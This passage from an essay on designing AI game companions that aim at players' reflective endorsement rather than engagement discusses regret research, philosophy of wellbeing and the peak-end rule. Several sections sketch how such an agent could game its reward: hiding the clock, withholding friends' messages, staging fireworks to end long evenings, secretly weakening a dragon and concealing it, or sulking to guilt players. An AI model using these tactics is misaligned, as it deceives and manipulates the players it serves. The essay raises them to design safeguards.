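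If such predictions worked for games, an AI player could use them to decide when to suggest a stopping point. It would have to do so tactfully, because some participants ignored or bypassed time limits on their phones, and one sometimes scrolled more after being told to stop. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a brief reminder of what the person had intended to do instead.

### Players who credit a game with changing them

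Some players look back on a game with gratitude. For *I Would Not Be This Version of Myself Today*, Devasia, Kenderova and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 adults, most of them recruited through Prolific. They asked each person to describe a very meaningful gaming experience, why it had mattered, and whether the resulting changes had affected their present life. About 78% believed the experience still had an effect.

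The most common effect, in 38% of responses, was a changed view of oneself or the world, usually for the better. In 35%, people had learned something or taken up a new activity, and in 23% they had made or strengthened a relationship. Fewer reported better health or an effect on their career. One player began to take treatment for depression seriously after identifying with a character in the *Danganronpa* series who was still ill but newly determined. Another said that *To the Moon* had given them the courage to start a relationship with the man who is now their husband. That game takes about four hours to finish, so an agent rewarded for playtime would earn little by recommending it.

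The survey cannot show how common such experiences are, because it asked only for meaningful ones. The players' explanations are also hard to check. Someone who made lifelong friends in *World of Warcraft* might have made them elsewhere, such as in a choir. The experiences had also happened an average of seven and a half years earlier, long enough for players' memories of them to change. Only 2 people mentioned nostalgia when explaining why the game had mattered at the time, but 36 did when explaining why it still mattered.

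Players may sometimes regret playing a game in the short term and feel grateful for it in the long term. About 22% of the respondents said they had started the game to distract themselves or escape from their circumstances. In the phone study by Ahmed and colleagues, people most often blamed their regret on sessions they had begun in order to avoid something. An AI player that discouraged all escapism might therefore prevent many regrets, but also a few experiences that players would have valued for years.

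### Regret as a target

Regret has a practical advantage over wellbeing as a target for an AI player. In the phone study by Ahmed and colleagues, only about 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people, and the rest was between sessions by the same person. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.72. If regret over games varies as much, detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two versions of an AI player needs about 515 players in each group, with one rating from each. The same calculation gave 63,000 for affect, mainly because the difference to be detected was much smaller.

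However, players may regret an evening of gaming only because they have heard that games are a waste of time. One of the people Schoetensack and colleagues interviewed enjoyed scrolling on TikTok, but immediately brought up claims that it is bad for mental health. The researchers found that people often regretted digital activities they had enjoyed, and think public discussion of harm makes this worse. Stigma may also keep players from expressing gratitude. In the survey by Devasia and colleagues, about a third of players had never discussed their meaningful experience with anyone, some because they were embarrassed.

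The best way to account for stigma is to compare regret across versions of the AI player instead of relying on its level. If stigma adds one point to everyone's regret under both policy A and policy B, the difference between them stays the same. This does not work if people feel more ashamed of long sessions than of short ones. In that case, developers could ask what the player would rather have done. "Slept, because I was exhausted the next day" describes a harm to the player, while "anything but a game" may only reflect a prejudice. But some players sincerely hold the standard they judge themselves by, and developers have no obvious right to discount it.

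Minimising regret can also discourage worthwhile risks. Suppose the AI player can suggest either quiet building, which is worth 5 to the player, or an expedition, which has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. If the expedition fails, the player knows that building would have been better and has a regret of 5. A player who stays home to build never finds out how the expedition would have gone, and may regret nothing. We assume here that regret equals the shortfall in value:

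| Suggestion | Average value | Average regret if the player sees only their own outcome | Average regret if the player sees both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Expedition | 6 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that minimises regret will suggest building if players see only their own outcome, and the expedition if they see both outcomes. When players see both, average regret is the average value of whichever outcome is better, 8 in this example, minus the average value of the suggested option. The 8 is the same whatever the agent suggests, so the option with the least regret is always the one with the highest average value. The bias against risk therefore arises because players don't see the outcome of the option they didn't take.

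Developers could sometimes simulate an expedition the player did not take. But showing people everything they missed would be unkind, and their regret may grow faster than the gap between what they got and what they could have had. A gentler method is to ask whether the decision was sensible given what the player knew at the time. According to research that Guo and colleagues review, whether people can justify a decision affects their regret independently of how it turned out.

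An agent could exploit the same lack of information to lower regret without improving anyone's evening. It would only have to keep players from noticing what else they could do, by covering the clock, failing to pass on a message from friends, or never mentioning the expedition. A player who does not know that it is one in the morning cannot yet regret being awake, and several people in the phone study by Ahmed and colleagues lost track of time while scrolling.

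To guard against this, someone other than the agent should ask the question, after reminding the player of the relevant facts. They might mention that the session lasted 150 minutes, that the player finished the planned wall after 60, and that two friends sent messages at nine. Such a list is easy to compile from game logs, but the choice of facts will influence the answer. A list of missed opportunities can make almost any evening seem regrettable, so the reminder should also include what the player built and whom they met. Logs also omit most alternatives outside the game, such as practising the piano.

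Even with accurate ratings, an agent that only minimises regret has no reason to make an evening good. It could score very well with short, harmless sessions that nobody remembers. Developers could instead use a scale that runs from strong regret to strong gladness, with zero for an evening about as good as the alternatives. If a player was glad to have finished the great hall, that would then raise the agent's score.

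## Reflective endorsement, and whether the later judgment should count for more

Reflective endorsement excludes judgments that are hasty, ill-informed or produced by manipulation. Philosophers developed the idea mainly to explain free will, moral obligation and what is good for a person. Most of the definition comes from three philosophers.

### Where the notion comes from

Harry Frankfurt, writing about free will in 1971, distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A player's craving for another match is a first-order desire. The same player's wish that the craving would go away is a second-order desire. Frankfurt's best-known example is a pair of drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving but gives in to it, while the other is pleased to have it and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thought only the willing addict takes the drug of his own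 free will, although logs of their drug use would look the same.

A second-order desire may itself be a whim. In the 1990s, Christine Korsgaard proposed a test in which people step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by consulting what she calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as "parent" or "loyal friend". A player who feels like skipping a raid that four friends depend on may conclude, as a loyal friend, that the feeling is not a reason to skip it.

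Someone can pass this test and still have the facts wrong. Peter Railton (1986) therefore imagines an adviser who is the same person, but who has full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation and makes no errors of reasoning. On his account, something is good for a person if this adviser would want the person to want it. In Railton's example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His adviser would want him to want clear liquids. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives a similar example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible.

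Frankfurt and Korsgaard were mostly concerned with people deciding what to do, and Railton's adviser is imaginary. Using their ideas to assess a real person's judgment of a past experience is an adaptation.

### Four conditions

A judgment is *considered* if the person reached it by comparing the evening with what they care about. Suppose the castle player gets a pop-up question about whether last night was worth it, and clicks "yes" only to close the window. That answer is not considered, even if the player knows every relevant fact, nobody has influenced them, and they would give the same answer next month.

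An *informed* judgment is one that no further relevant fact would overturn. Suppose another player sells a blue stone to a trader, thinks it over for a week and remains glad for years. The player never learns that the stone was the only one on the server, and knowing this would have changed their mind. Nobody hid the fact, so the player was uninformed but not manipulated.

A judgment is *free of manipulation* if nobody produced it by exploiting weaknesses in how the person thinks. Suppose the AI player sulks whenever its human teammate logs off early, until the human feels that leaving is a betrayal. The human knows exactly what happened and has thought about it at length, but still judges out of guilt and reaches the same verdict every time. This condition is needed because a thorough manipulator could instil second-order desires as easily as first-order ones. It is hard to apply because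 philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

A *stable* judgment does not depend on mood or the time of day. A player might carefully review a long raid and approve of it on Sunday, disapprove on Monday and approve again on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between. Stability adds something useful to the other conditions because a developer who asked this player on a single day would get an arbitrary answer. A stable judgment can still change, since people should change their minds when they learn something.

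All four conditions are matters of degree. For an ordinary evening, a few minutes' thought and a handful of facts may be enough.

### The argument for aiming at endorsement

The case for building an agent that aims at endorsement instead of engagement can be set out like this:

1. An agent that acts for a person should promote what is good for that person by the person's own standards.
2. Engagement can rise while the person's evenings get worse by those standards.
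3. People judge an experience better afterwards than while it is going on.
4. A later judgment that is also considered, informed, free of manipulation and stable is therefore the best available guide to what is good for the person by their own standards.
5. So the agent should aim at endorsement instead of engagement.

The appeal to the person's own standards reflects the common intuition that the ends by which we judge the success of a life should not be completely alien to the person living it (*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*). People who think that knowledge or achievement is good for everyone, whether or not they care about it, will reject this starting point. The two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how engagement can rise as a person's evenings get worse.

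Moving from treating reflective endorsement as the best guide to making it an agent's objective assumes that it stays reliable when the agent optimises for it. Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt this. But the argument depends most on the claim that people judge better afterwards. By then they know how things turned out, no longer feel the pull of the next match, and can see what they missed by spending the evening playing. However, they may also have forgotten much of the evening, become attached to the result, or changed what they value.

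### Being glad afterwards

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when a prediction of later gladness is a good reason to act. Harman reasoned that she should work on a philosophy paper rather than see a film, because the next day she would be glad she had. A fourteen-year-old girl could reason in the same way that she should conceive now, because she will love the child and be glad she had it. The girl's inference seems bad, even though her prediction is accurate and her later gladness will be reasonable.

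Such reasoning would always be sound if the principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires were true. According to this principle, you should now have any reasonable preference that you reasonably expect to have later, provided you will be no worse at judging facts and values by then. A parallel principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so you can defer to a future self who is at least as well informed as you are now, as you would to an expert. Preferences have no such fixed aim. A mother can reasonably prefer a world that contains her child while admitting that things would have gone much better if she had waited. Before she conceives, she has no child to love, so nothing yet makes that preference reasonable.

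The girl will be glad either way, because if she waits she will love a different child, but having the baby at fourteen would still be a mistake. Harman thinks that saying the two predictions cancel out misses the main problem, which is that we tend to assume neither option can be a mistake when both would leave us glad. Choosing the option that would leave us gladder can also be a mistake. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would be intensely glad to have had it. If she does not have it, she will be only mildly glad of her decision, because prudence does not produce feelings as strong as love does.

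Mary's case shows a problem for developers who compare versions of an AI player by average gladness. Suppose one version introduces every newcomer to a close-knit guild, a standing team of players, whose schedule causes some of them to fail their degrees. Those players may be very glad anyway because they love their new friends. People who played with the other version and graduated may be only mildly glad to have played less. The version that harmed people's studies would then get the higher score.

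Harman accepts that later gladness is usually a good reason to believe the choice was right, unless something defeats that reason. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Someone who worked on the paper is glad because it was the better choice, whereas the mother is glad out of love. These defeaters are probably absent for most evenings of play, since love for someone is rarely why people are glad they went to bed at ten.

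Harman also discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which the passage of time alone reverses a preference. On Thursday, a patient would choose a painful operation on Sunday over a more painful one on Saturday. The patient wakes on Sunday, unable to remember whether Saturday's operation took place, and hopes that it did, because then the pain would be over. Harman considers both preferences reasonable. Similarly, a player who looks back on a wretched month of raids may give the misery less weight than they would have in advance, now that it is over.

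Regret might mislead in the opposite way. Harman leaves open whether people can have a reasonable aversion to something that was their best choice. If they can, an agent that avoided every choice people later regret would sometimes avoid the best one.

### Later selves with different values

In Parfit's most famous case of changing ideals, a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will one day inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask. He is more experienced by then, but his younger self would have called the change in his ideals corruption, and more experience does not settle which of them is right.

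Future selves seem to have some authority. Someone who is not hungry now still has a reason to buy food for tomorrow. Parfit thought theories that base all reasons on desires could not explain this. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer thinks Parfit was partly right, because our future reasons sometimes, but not always, have authority in present decisions.

L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they cannot imagine beforehand. In one of Paul's examples, everyone who has become a vampire recommends it, but they are judging as vampires. Paul considers parenthood similar. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is beyond imagining, and adds that even if it were, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what other people say about its value. Harman considers the objection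 that parents' testimony may be unreliable, because they may treat their gladness that their children exist as evidence that becoming a parent was a good choice. A newcomer who asks veterans whether a game is worth two years faces the same difficulty, because the veterans may have met their closest friends while playing it.

Preferences can also adapt to whatever is available. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A player whose friends have all moved to another game may come to think that building alone is better anyway. We could test whether this preference is adaptive by asking whether it would vanish if the friends returned. Elster distinguished such unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which he did not consider a defect. People can be too quick to call a preference adaptive.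 Harman cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who criticises the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf merely have adaptive preferences.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which people choose by taking a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Consider an invented player who rates building at 8 and raiding at 2, but after a year of raids would rate raiding at 9. We ignore past selves and give the later self weight w and the present self weight 1 − w. Building scores 8, since the player who keeps building keeps the same values. Raiding scores

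2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w,

which exceeds 8 only if w is above 6/7. An agent that counts only the later judgment sets w to 1, and will therefore turn the builder into a raider for a gain of one point. With equal weights, raiding scores 5.5 and the agent leaves the builder alone. The calculation assumes that an 8 means the same to both selves, and people may reasonably disagree about the weights.

### Objections to the fully informed adviser

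Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the informed condition makes accounts like Railton's unworkable. To compare the lives open to someone, the adviser must know what each is like to live, and a written report cannot convey that. If the adviser lives them one after another, the earlier lives will affect the experience of the later ones. For example, someone who already knows how a mystery game ends cannot find out what it is like to play it for the first time. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear how all the memories could later be combined for a fair comparison. Sobel also worries that a fully informed adviser might find our ordinary lives so limited that it would not want us to go on living them.

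Connie Rosati doubts that the adviser would have any authority. One objection, which Norlin (1995) reports in a review of Rosati's article, is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The adviser has experienced so much that they may have become a stranger, and a person can reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should matter. Rosati also argues that such accounts identify people with their current motives, although people's ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that these ideals are part of a person's motives, so the adviser can take them into account.

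Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds another limit. The adviser cannot reasonably want a person to have a desire that would be irrational given what that person could learn. Suppose the adviser knows that the castle player would love Gothic vaulting, but nothing in the player's experience suggests this. If the adviser also has no reliable way to tell them, the player has no good reason to acquire the desire.

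These objections are most serious for choices between whole lives. Judging one evening takes far less knowledge, and the player was there. Under a modest version of the informed condition, we need to check only whether particular facts, such as the length of the session or the cause of the collapsed wall, would change the player's verdict. Rosati's question about authority still applies on this smaller scale, since a player who had studied every log might become too fussy about how they spend their leisure. A reminder should therefore include enough to correct mistakes without making the player feel they have to care about every minute.

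### Misery that a player endorses

Games also cast doubt on judgments made during play. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, argues that people can temporarily take on a goal, such as reaching a summit, for the experience of pursuing it. Nguyen calls this striving play, and contrasts it with achievement play, in which the player really wants to win. Striving play reverses the usual order, in which we choose means to reach an end.

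Nguyen (2023), in *Games Unlike Life*, separates the local goal from the larger purpose. Several climbers may all be trying to reach the top of the same route, but one wants to improve their footwork, another enjoys moving gracefully, and a third wants to impress friends. Afterwards, each can ask whether the climb was worth it for that purpose, or discover a purpose they had not expected. A climber may be furious at slipping and still endorse the whole afternoon, including that fury.

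An AI player that maximised moment-to-moment pleasure would spoil this kind of play by removing the frustration, just as one that finished the castle overnight would. Nguyen's account therefore gives a reason to prefer later judgments that does not depend on players being impulsive. The striving player deliberately sets aside the larger purpose during play, and can properly assess it only after stepping back.

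Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, argues that the separation is less clean than Nguyen suggests. Even skilled and absorbed players keep thinking about their friends' feelings, and striving play often slips into simply wanting to win. Habits formed in a game can also carry over into the rest of life. Someone who plays Monopoly only to please a child may become quicker to notice chances to exploit other people's money troubles. If so, a player who steps back to judge the game may be using standards that shifted slightly during play.

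Hurka (2022) questions a different part of Nguyen's account, the claim that much of the value of striving play lies in aesthetic experience, such as the grace of a climb. Hurka argues that much of the value of games lies in achieving something difficult. A player who beats a secretly weakened dragon may have as good an experience as if the dragon had been at full strength, but if Hurka is right, they have missed the achievement they came for.

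### Scores that replace values

A game's score is usually harmless because players stop caring about it when they finish. Nguyen's *Value Capture* describes the danger of a score they keep caring about. Value capture begins when a person whose values are rich, subtle or still developing enters a setting that offers a simplified version of some value, often as a number. The person adopts that version as given, and it comes to dominate how they reason about that part of life. Nguyen gives the example of a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend to get more steps on their fitness trackers.

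A person can use a number without value capture. They may count steps for three months, then ask whether they feel healthier and drop the count if they do not. They are still judging the count by their wider idea of health. But Nguyen also describes people who still say that they value health while judging their health entirely by the count, which he calls application capture.

Application capture is a serious problem for endorsement because a sincere endorsement may be a result of the change it is supposed to assess. For example, a player may sincerely believe that a good evening is one spent with friends. Asked whether last night was good, the player thinks carefully, remembers rising twelve places in the builders' rankings, and says yes. Frankfurt's test may not detect the capture, because a captured person can be wholehearted, with no second-order desire to be otherwise. Capture can also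 be voluntary, as when people buy fitness trackers to change what motivates them.

Nguyen objects to value capture because standard values fit individuals badly. As a climber, Nguyen first tried to advance up the official difficulty scale and was miserable, then found rest and happiness in climbing elegant routes with as much control as possible. Dread and boredom were evidence that the official goal did not suit Nguyen, and a captured person stops acting on such evidence. Misery therefore needs interpretation, because a striving player may endorse it for the sake of the struggle, while a captured player may endorse it only because the number went up. Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026) gives the core question of Nguyen's latest book as "Is this the game you really want to be playing?" That is a better question to ask a captured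 player than whether the evening was a success.

In *The Value of Value Capture*, Ridge (2021) objects that value capture can make a life go better. Nguyen had allowed that turning an activity into a game is fairly safe when the real goal is simple, as in learning a language. Ridge points to cases where the real values are subtle and losing sight of them helps. For someone at high risk of alcoholism, drinking occasionally might be ideal, but judging each drink on its merits could end in disaster. An app that counts every minute of sobriety may help by encouraging the inaccurate but beneficial belief that no drink is ever worth it.

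Suppose a late night of play is worth 3 to the player that night but makes each of the other 29 nights of the month worse by 0.2, a total loss of 5.8. Staying up is better for that night's self, whatever happens on the other nights. But if every night's self reasons this way, each ends up with 3 − 5.8 = −2.8 instead of 0. A streak counter for early nights can prevent this by making the player believe that breaking the streak is always a mistake. That belief is false, since a friend's farewell party worth 10 would outweigh the 5.8 lost, but a player who starts looking for exceptions may find one every night.

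Ridge acknowledges that such beliefs can backfire. Some evidence suggests that people who think a single drink ruins everything may start binge drinking after one lapse. So whether capture helps depends on the case. Where it does help, someone who has come to think the run is sacred is a poor judge of why. They understood the reason better when they chose the counter, knowing its purpose.

### Three hard cases

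Three nights a week for four months, a raider's guild tries to kill the same boss, and it succeeds only on the last night. The raider is miserable most nights. A year later, the raider knows what they sacrificed for the raids, has thought it over and is glad they did it. If we added up the nightly ratings, the whole period would count as bad. But *Well-Being and Time* argues that two lives with equal sums of momentary wellbeing need not be equally good, and compares a life that rises from deprivation to success with one that declines from early triumph to misery. The raider's four months may likewise have been better than the sum suggests, because they ended in victory.

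It matters whether the raider wanted the struggle at the time. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* notes that it is unclear what to say about a desire about a past event if the person did not have that desire when the event happened. A striving player wanted the struggle while it lasted, but a raider who hated every night and approved only after winning may just be glad to have won.

We could learn more by asking guilds that never beat the boss. If their members are glad too, the struggle was probably worth having, but if only the winners are glad, starting was a gamble. Suppose one guild in four wins, and members rate the four months on a scale where negative numbers mean regret and positive numbers mean gladness. If winners rate them at +8 and losers at −4, the average is (8 − 3 × 4)/4 = −1, so an AI player that recommended the raid based only on what winners said would be giving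 bad advice.

A player might join a game to build quietly and at first dislike competition. After two years of ranked seasons, the player loves competing, finds building dull, and endorses the change with full knowledge of how it happened. The game's role in shaping this taste does not discredit it. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend, then developed a different way of listening from the friend's. We would therefore want to know whether the player has made the love of competition their own or merely wants whatever the ranking rewards.

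If the new taste is genuine, the person's endorsement is good evidence that the AI player should now offer them competitive matches. Even then, it is weak evidence that turning them from a builder into a competitor benefited them, because they might have been just as glad to remain a builder. Harman discusses someone who expects the army to make them tougher and more respectful of authority, and to make them value those traits. Their later approval may be reasonable, but it does not give them a reason to enlist. Formal models of agents that change preferences have to deal with the same problem.

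**Approval that depends on ignorance.** A player kills a dragon after an hour's fight and still treasures the memory months later, unaware that the AI player had halved the dragon's health. The player would stop approving if they found out, so this is not reflective endorsement, as with the sabotaged castle wall. An agent rewarded for this approval would gain by keeping the secret, as it could by hiding that an opponent is an AI.

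However, players can endorse an evening even if some facts were hidden from them. People who play a mystery game want the solution hidden, and some players would accept a game that quietly adjusts its difficulty if they knew in general that it might. They can endorse the rule without knowing each time the game applies it. Similarly, the dragon slayer's approval would still hold if the player had agreed to hidden help in advance and still stood by that agreement. A player who wanted to find out whether they could kill the dragon alone would not have agreed. Telling that player the truth now would spoil a happy memory without restoring the fight they wanted, so the AI player should not have helped in the first place.

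## How to collect judgments after the fact

A player's judgment of a session depends partly on when developers ask for it and how they word the question. They can ask during play, as the player leaves, the next day or months later, and the timing affects both what the player remembers and which players are still around to answer.

### During play and at the end of a session

The mood reports from *PowerWash Simulator* described earlier came from pop-ups in a special edition of the game. Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) describe the pop-ups in *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being*. Each contained one item, either the mood question or a statement to rate, such as "I was enjoying playing Powerwash Simulator just now." Pop-ups appeared at most six times an hour and at least five minutes apart. Players could not move their character until they answered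 or clicked "Skip". To fit the questions into the game's story, Vuorre and colleagues had a new character called "The Researchers" deliver them.

Answers to prompts like these hardly depend on memory. But the prompts reach only people who put up with interruptions. Players also unlocked a decoration with every 12 answers, so some may have clicked through questions to get one. Frequent players also supply more of the answers. The median player contributed five sessions, while the busiest tenth contributed at least 19 each. If developers average all the answers, someone with 19 sessions counts as much as 19 people with one session each. They should average within players first, or use a statistical model that treats sessions by the same player as related.

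Experience sampling asks people short questions on their phones several times a day, whatever they are doing, so it can collect answers after play ends, when in-game prompts stop. Vuorre and colleagues expect it to help show whether the better mood during play lasts after the session. A prompt at work the next morning might also reveal tiredness that in-game questions would miss.

These methods record how people feel, whereas a rating at the end of a session can record a judgment, such as whether the evening was worth the player's time. The player remembers the session well at that point but has not yet felt the effects of staying up late, so the answer is still immediate feedback. Some players will never see the question because they close the program in anger after a defeat. Showing it at the next login instead would miss everyone who does not come back.

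### The peak-end rule

When people look back on an experience, they tend to give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end (the peak-end rule) and little weight to its length (duration neglect). In the best-known experiment, reported in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993), people held a hand in 14°C water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. In an earlier study, people watched plotless films, from penguins at play to an amputation, in versions that differed threefold in length. A weighted average of the peak and the final moment predicted their overall ratings well, and length did not improve the prediction.

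An invented example shows what this could do to ratings of an AI player. Suppose a player rates their enjoyment every ten minutes from 0 to 10, and would have enjoyed other activities at a constant 5. In its simplest form, the rule predicts that the remembered rating is the average of the highest and the last rating:

| Evening | Ratings | Total gain over other activities | Average | Peak-end prediction |
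|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, quiet ending | 6, 7, 9, 7, 7, 6 | 12 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Short, ends with a lost duel | 6, 7, 9, 7, 7, 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Long, ends with fireworks | 6, 7, 9, 7, 7, 6, then 4 eight times, then 8 | 7 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The long evening adds 80 dull minutes and benefits the player least, but the peak-end rule predicts that they will remember it as the best. An AI player rewarded for ratings could therefore learn to end every long evening with fireworks. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines the ethics of a similar practice in medicine.

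The peak-end rule describes real memories only loosely. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall evaluations. The effect of an experience's length was close to zero. However, the plain average of all moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. On most evenings the peak, the end and the average probably rise and fall together, so a remembered rating may be a fair summary. It is a poor summary of unusual evenings like the long one in the table, and an agent that maximises the rating would have a reason to produce such evenings.

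The peak-end effect also seems weaker in games than in tests with cold water. Gutwin and colleagues (2016), in *Peak-End Effects on Player Experience in Casual Games*, rearranged the easy and hard parts of otherwise identical games. One experiment used a pattern-matching game based on *Bejeweled* and a game of quick reactions. Another used a shootout game and varied the order of parts that were too easy, too hard or matched to each player's measured skill. The order strongly affected how challenging people remembered the games to be. Its effects on fun, enjoyment and the wish to repeat a game were only sometimes significant, but they never contradicted the peak-end rule.

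Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin (2017) found in *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* that only one of eight tests of the wish to repeat came out as predicted. Even if order made no difference, eight independent tests would give at least one significant result about a third of the time. Cockburn and colleagues then studied a simple computer task, dragging objects into place with automatic help that either worked or got in the way. Among 46 people, 63% preferred the sequence with the better ending, too few to rule out chance. With 73 people and a stronger contrast between good and bad help, the effect of the ending was clear. Players may likewise judge an AI player's help partly by the last thing it did.

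Back (2025) found that peak and end effects in reports of wellbeing depended on whether the question was global or more specific, so developers could ask separately about the building, the company and the last half hour.

Giving weight to the ending is sometimes reasonable. The raider whose guild finally beat the boss has a reason to care how the four months ended. Developers can check whether a player is making a mistake by showing them a record of the whole evening and asking again. If the player's judgment changes, they had forgotten or underweighted something they care about.

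### Going back over the evening

In day reconstruction, people divide the previous day into episodes and write down what they did in each, with whom, and how they felt. This prompts them to recall the dull parts too, and to record the sleep or work around their play. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites such data from three national samples, in which the average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how people rated the day, and endings hardly mattered. The peak-end rule may therefore apply less to an ordinary day than to a short painful experience. But people may fill gaps in memory with what they assume they felt. Game logs can supply the times and events, but not the feelings.

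In stimulated recall, players watch a recording of their own play and describe what they were thinking during the game. The recording lets them correct mistakes about what happened, but researchers cannot tell from it whether players are remembering their thoughts or making up plausible ones as they watch.

In *SAVEstate*, Devasia, Newman and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by having players leave notes for themselves. While playing, players type a comment or choose an emoticon, and the software links it to that moment in a screen recording. Afterwards they go through their notes, jump to the matching scenes, and can delete notes or add a reflection on the session. Researchers can let players choose when to leave notes, suggest occasions such as a defeat or a surprise, or have the software prompt for a note.

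The researchers tried the method with three groups, who made 1,631 notes in about 41 hours of recordings, or one every 90 seconds:

- Eight teenagers played the mystery game *Tacoma* over a month and discussed it online each week.
- Seventeen adults played games of their own choice for two weeks.
- Ten pupils aged 11 to 14 spent an hour in class on a game about misinformation.

The notes let researchers follow a thought from the moment of play to a later discussion. One teenager noted during *Tacoma* that a company had ignored a medical AI's decline, and later wrote that the game had worsened their opinion of replacing workers with AI. But notable links to life outside the game appeared only in the notes from the class, where the instructions asked for them. Developers who want players to weigh an evening of play against the rest of their lives will probably have to ask them to do so.

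Taking notes also changed the experience. Some adults said it made sessions feel more intentional, and one was glad to see how long they had been playing. Others felt watched, and one said they had "put on a performance". A teenager said it weakened the story's emotional impact. Devasia and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for fast multiplayer games and for first playthroughs of games meant to be moving. Many of the adults were games researchers, who may be unusually willing to annotate.

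On the castle server, a player could press one key to mark each moment when the AI player did something welcome or annoying, and explain the marks later. This would barely interrupt building. In the three trials, players gave their interpretations of games but did not judge whether the time was well spent, so developers would have to add that question to the review.

### Surveys weeks or months later

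A delayed survey gives consequences time to appear, such as a failed exam or a new friendship, but memory fades in the meantime. According to research cited in *End-of-visit experience*, the influence of an event's peak and end weakens between three and seven weeks afterward. People then rely less on details and more on general knowledge about that kind of event.

After three months, a player may therefore be less influenced by the fireworks but report a general belief, such as that building with friends is fun, instead of judging that particular evening. Later events can also affect the answer. For example, an unpopular update can make players think worse of evenings they enjoyed before it. A short reminder of the evening should help with both problems.

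### Choices instead of ratings

Players use rating scales differently, so a 7 from one may mean the same as a 5 from another. Cockburn and colleagues therefore prefer to ask which of two experiences a person would repeat. The answer gives an overall judgment without singling out fun or difficulty, but it doesn't show how strong the preference is. It is also subject to errors of memory, which affected people's answers to the same question in the cold-water trials.

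Asking people whether they would play again works badly for some games. Someone who has solved a mystery may not want to solve it again, but still be very glad they did. A better question is "If you could go back to the start of that evening, knowing how it would go, would you spend it the same way?"

Players show that they mean what they say when they make a choice that has consequences. On a quiet afternoon, the developers could offer players a setting that stops the AI player from proposing new tasks after 10 p.m. for the next week. Players who choose it presumably do not endorse the late proposals. The limit has to be hard to undo in the moment. Ahmed and colleagues cite a review which found that strict lockouts work better than notifications but often frustrate users. They also cite a trial with 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened, with the option to cancel, reduced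 openings by 57% over six weeks, which suggests that many of those openings were not worth a few seconds' wait to the users.

Players could also make a paid commitment, such as a €5 deposit that they lose if they play past ten. A deposit is stronger evidence than a limit that is free to set, but €5 means more to a student than to a surgeon. Some people will set limits because they think they ought to, and others will refuse because they have no trouble stopping.

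Developers can also ask players how much they would have to be paid to give up the AI player for a week. Players who ask for a lot would miss it, but the reason could be either craving or approval. A player who asks for a lot and also sets the ten o'clock limit probably values the AI's help but not its attempts to prolong the evening.

### What standard questionnaires leave out

Researchers often measure player experience with the Game Experience Questionnaire. According to *The effects of video racing games on risk-taking*, its dimensions include immersion, flow (deep absorption), competence, challenge, tension, and positive and negative affect. Players rate statements such as "I thought it was fun", "I felt bored" and "I lost track of time" from 0 to 4.

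*Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* reports good reliability for the questionnaire, with values of 0.71 to 0.89 for how consistently people answer related items. But a scale can produce consistent answers without measuring what developers need to know. The same study used the flow items to measure "dark flow" in people playing slot machines. Losing track of time raises the flow score whether the player was happily absorbed or had meant to stop two hours earlier.

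None of the dimensions covers whether the session was worth the time, what the player gave up for it, or whether they would have approved of everything that happened. Devasia and colleagues observe that the usual methods of games research were built to evaluate features such as flow, immersion and playability, and are poorly suited to studying reflection and personal growth. In *Off-Peak*, Tyack and Mekler (2021) note that games research in their field has concentrated on peak experiences, although much play is ordinary. The gaming life fit ratings described earlier come closer to measuring endorsement, but for now developers will have to add their own questions.

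### Taking the product away

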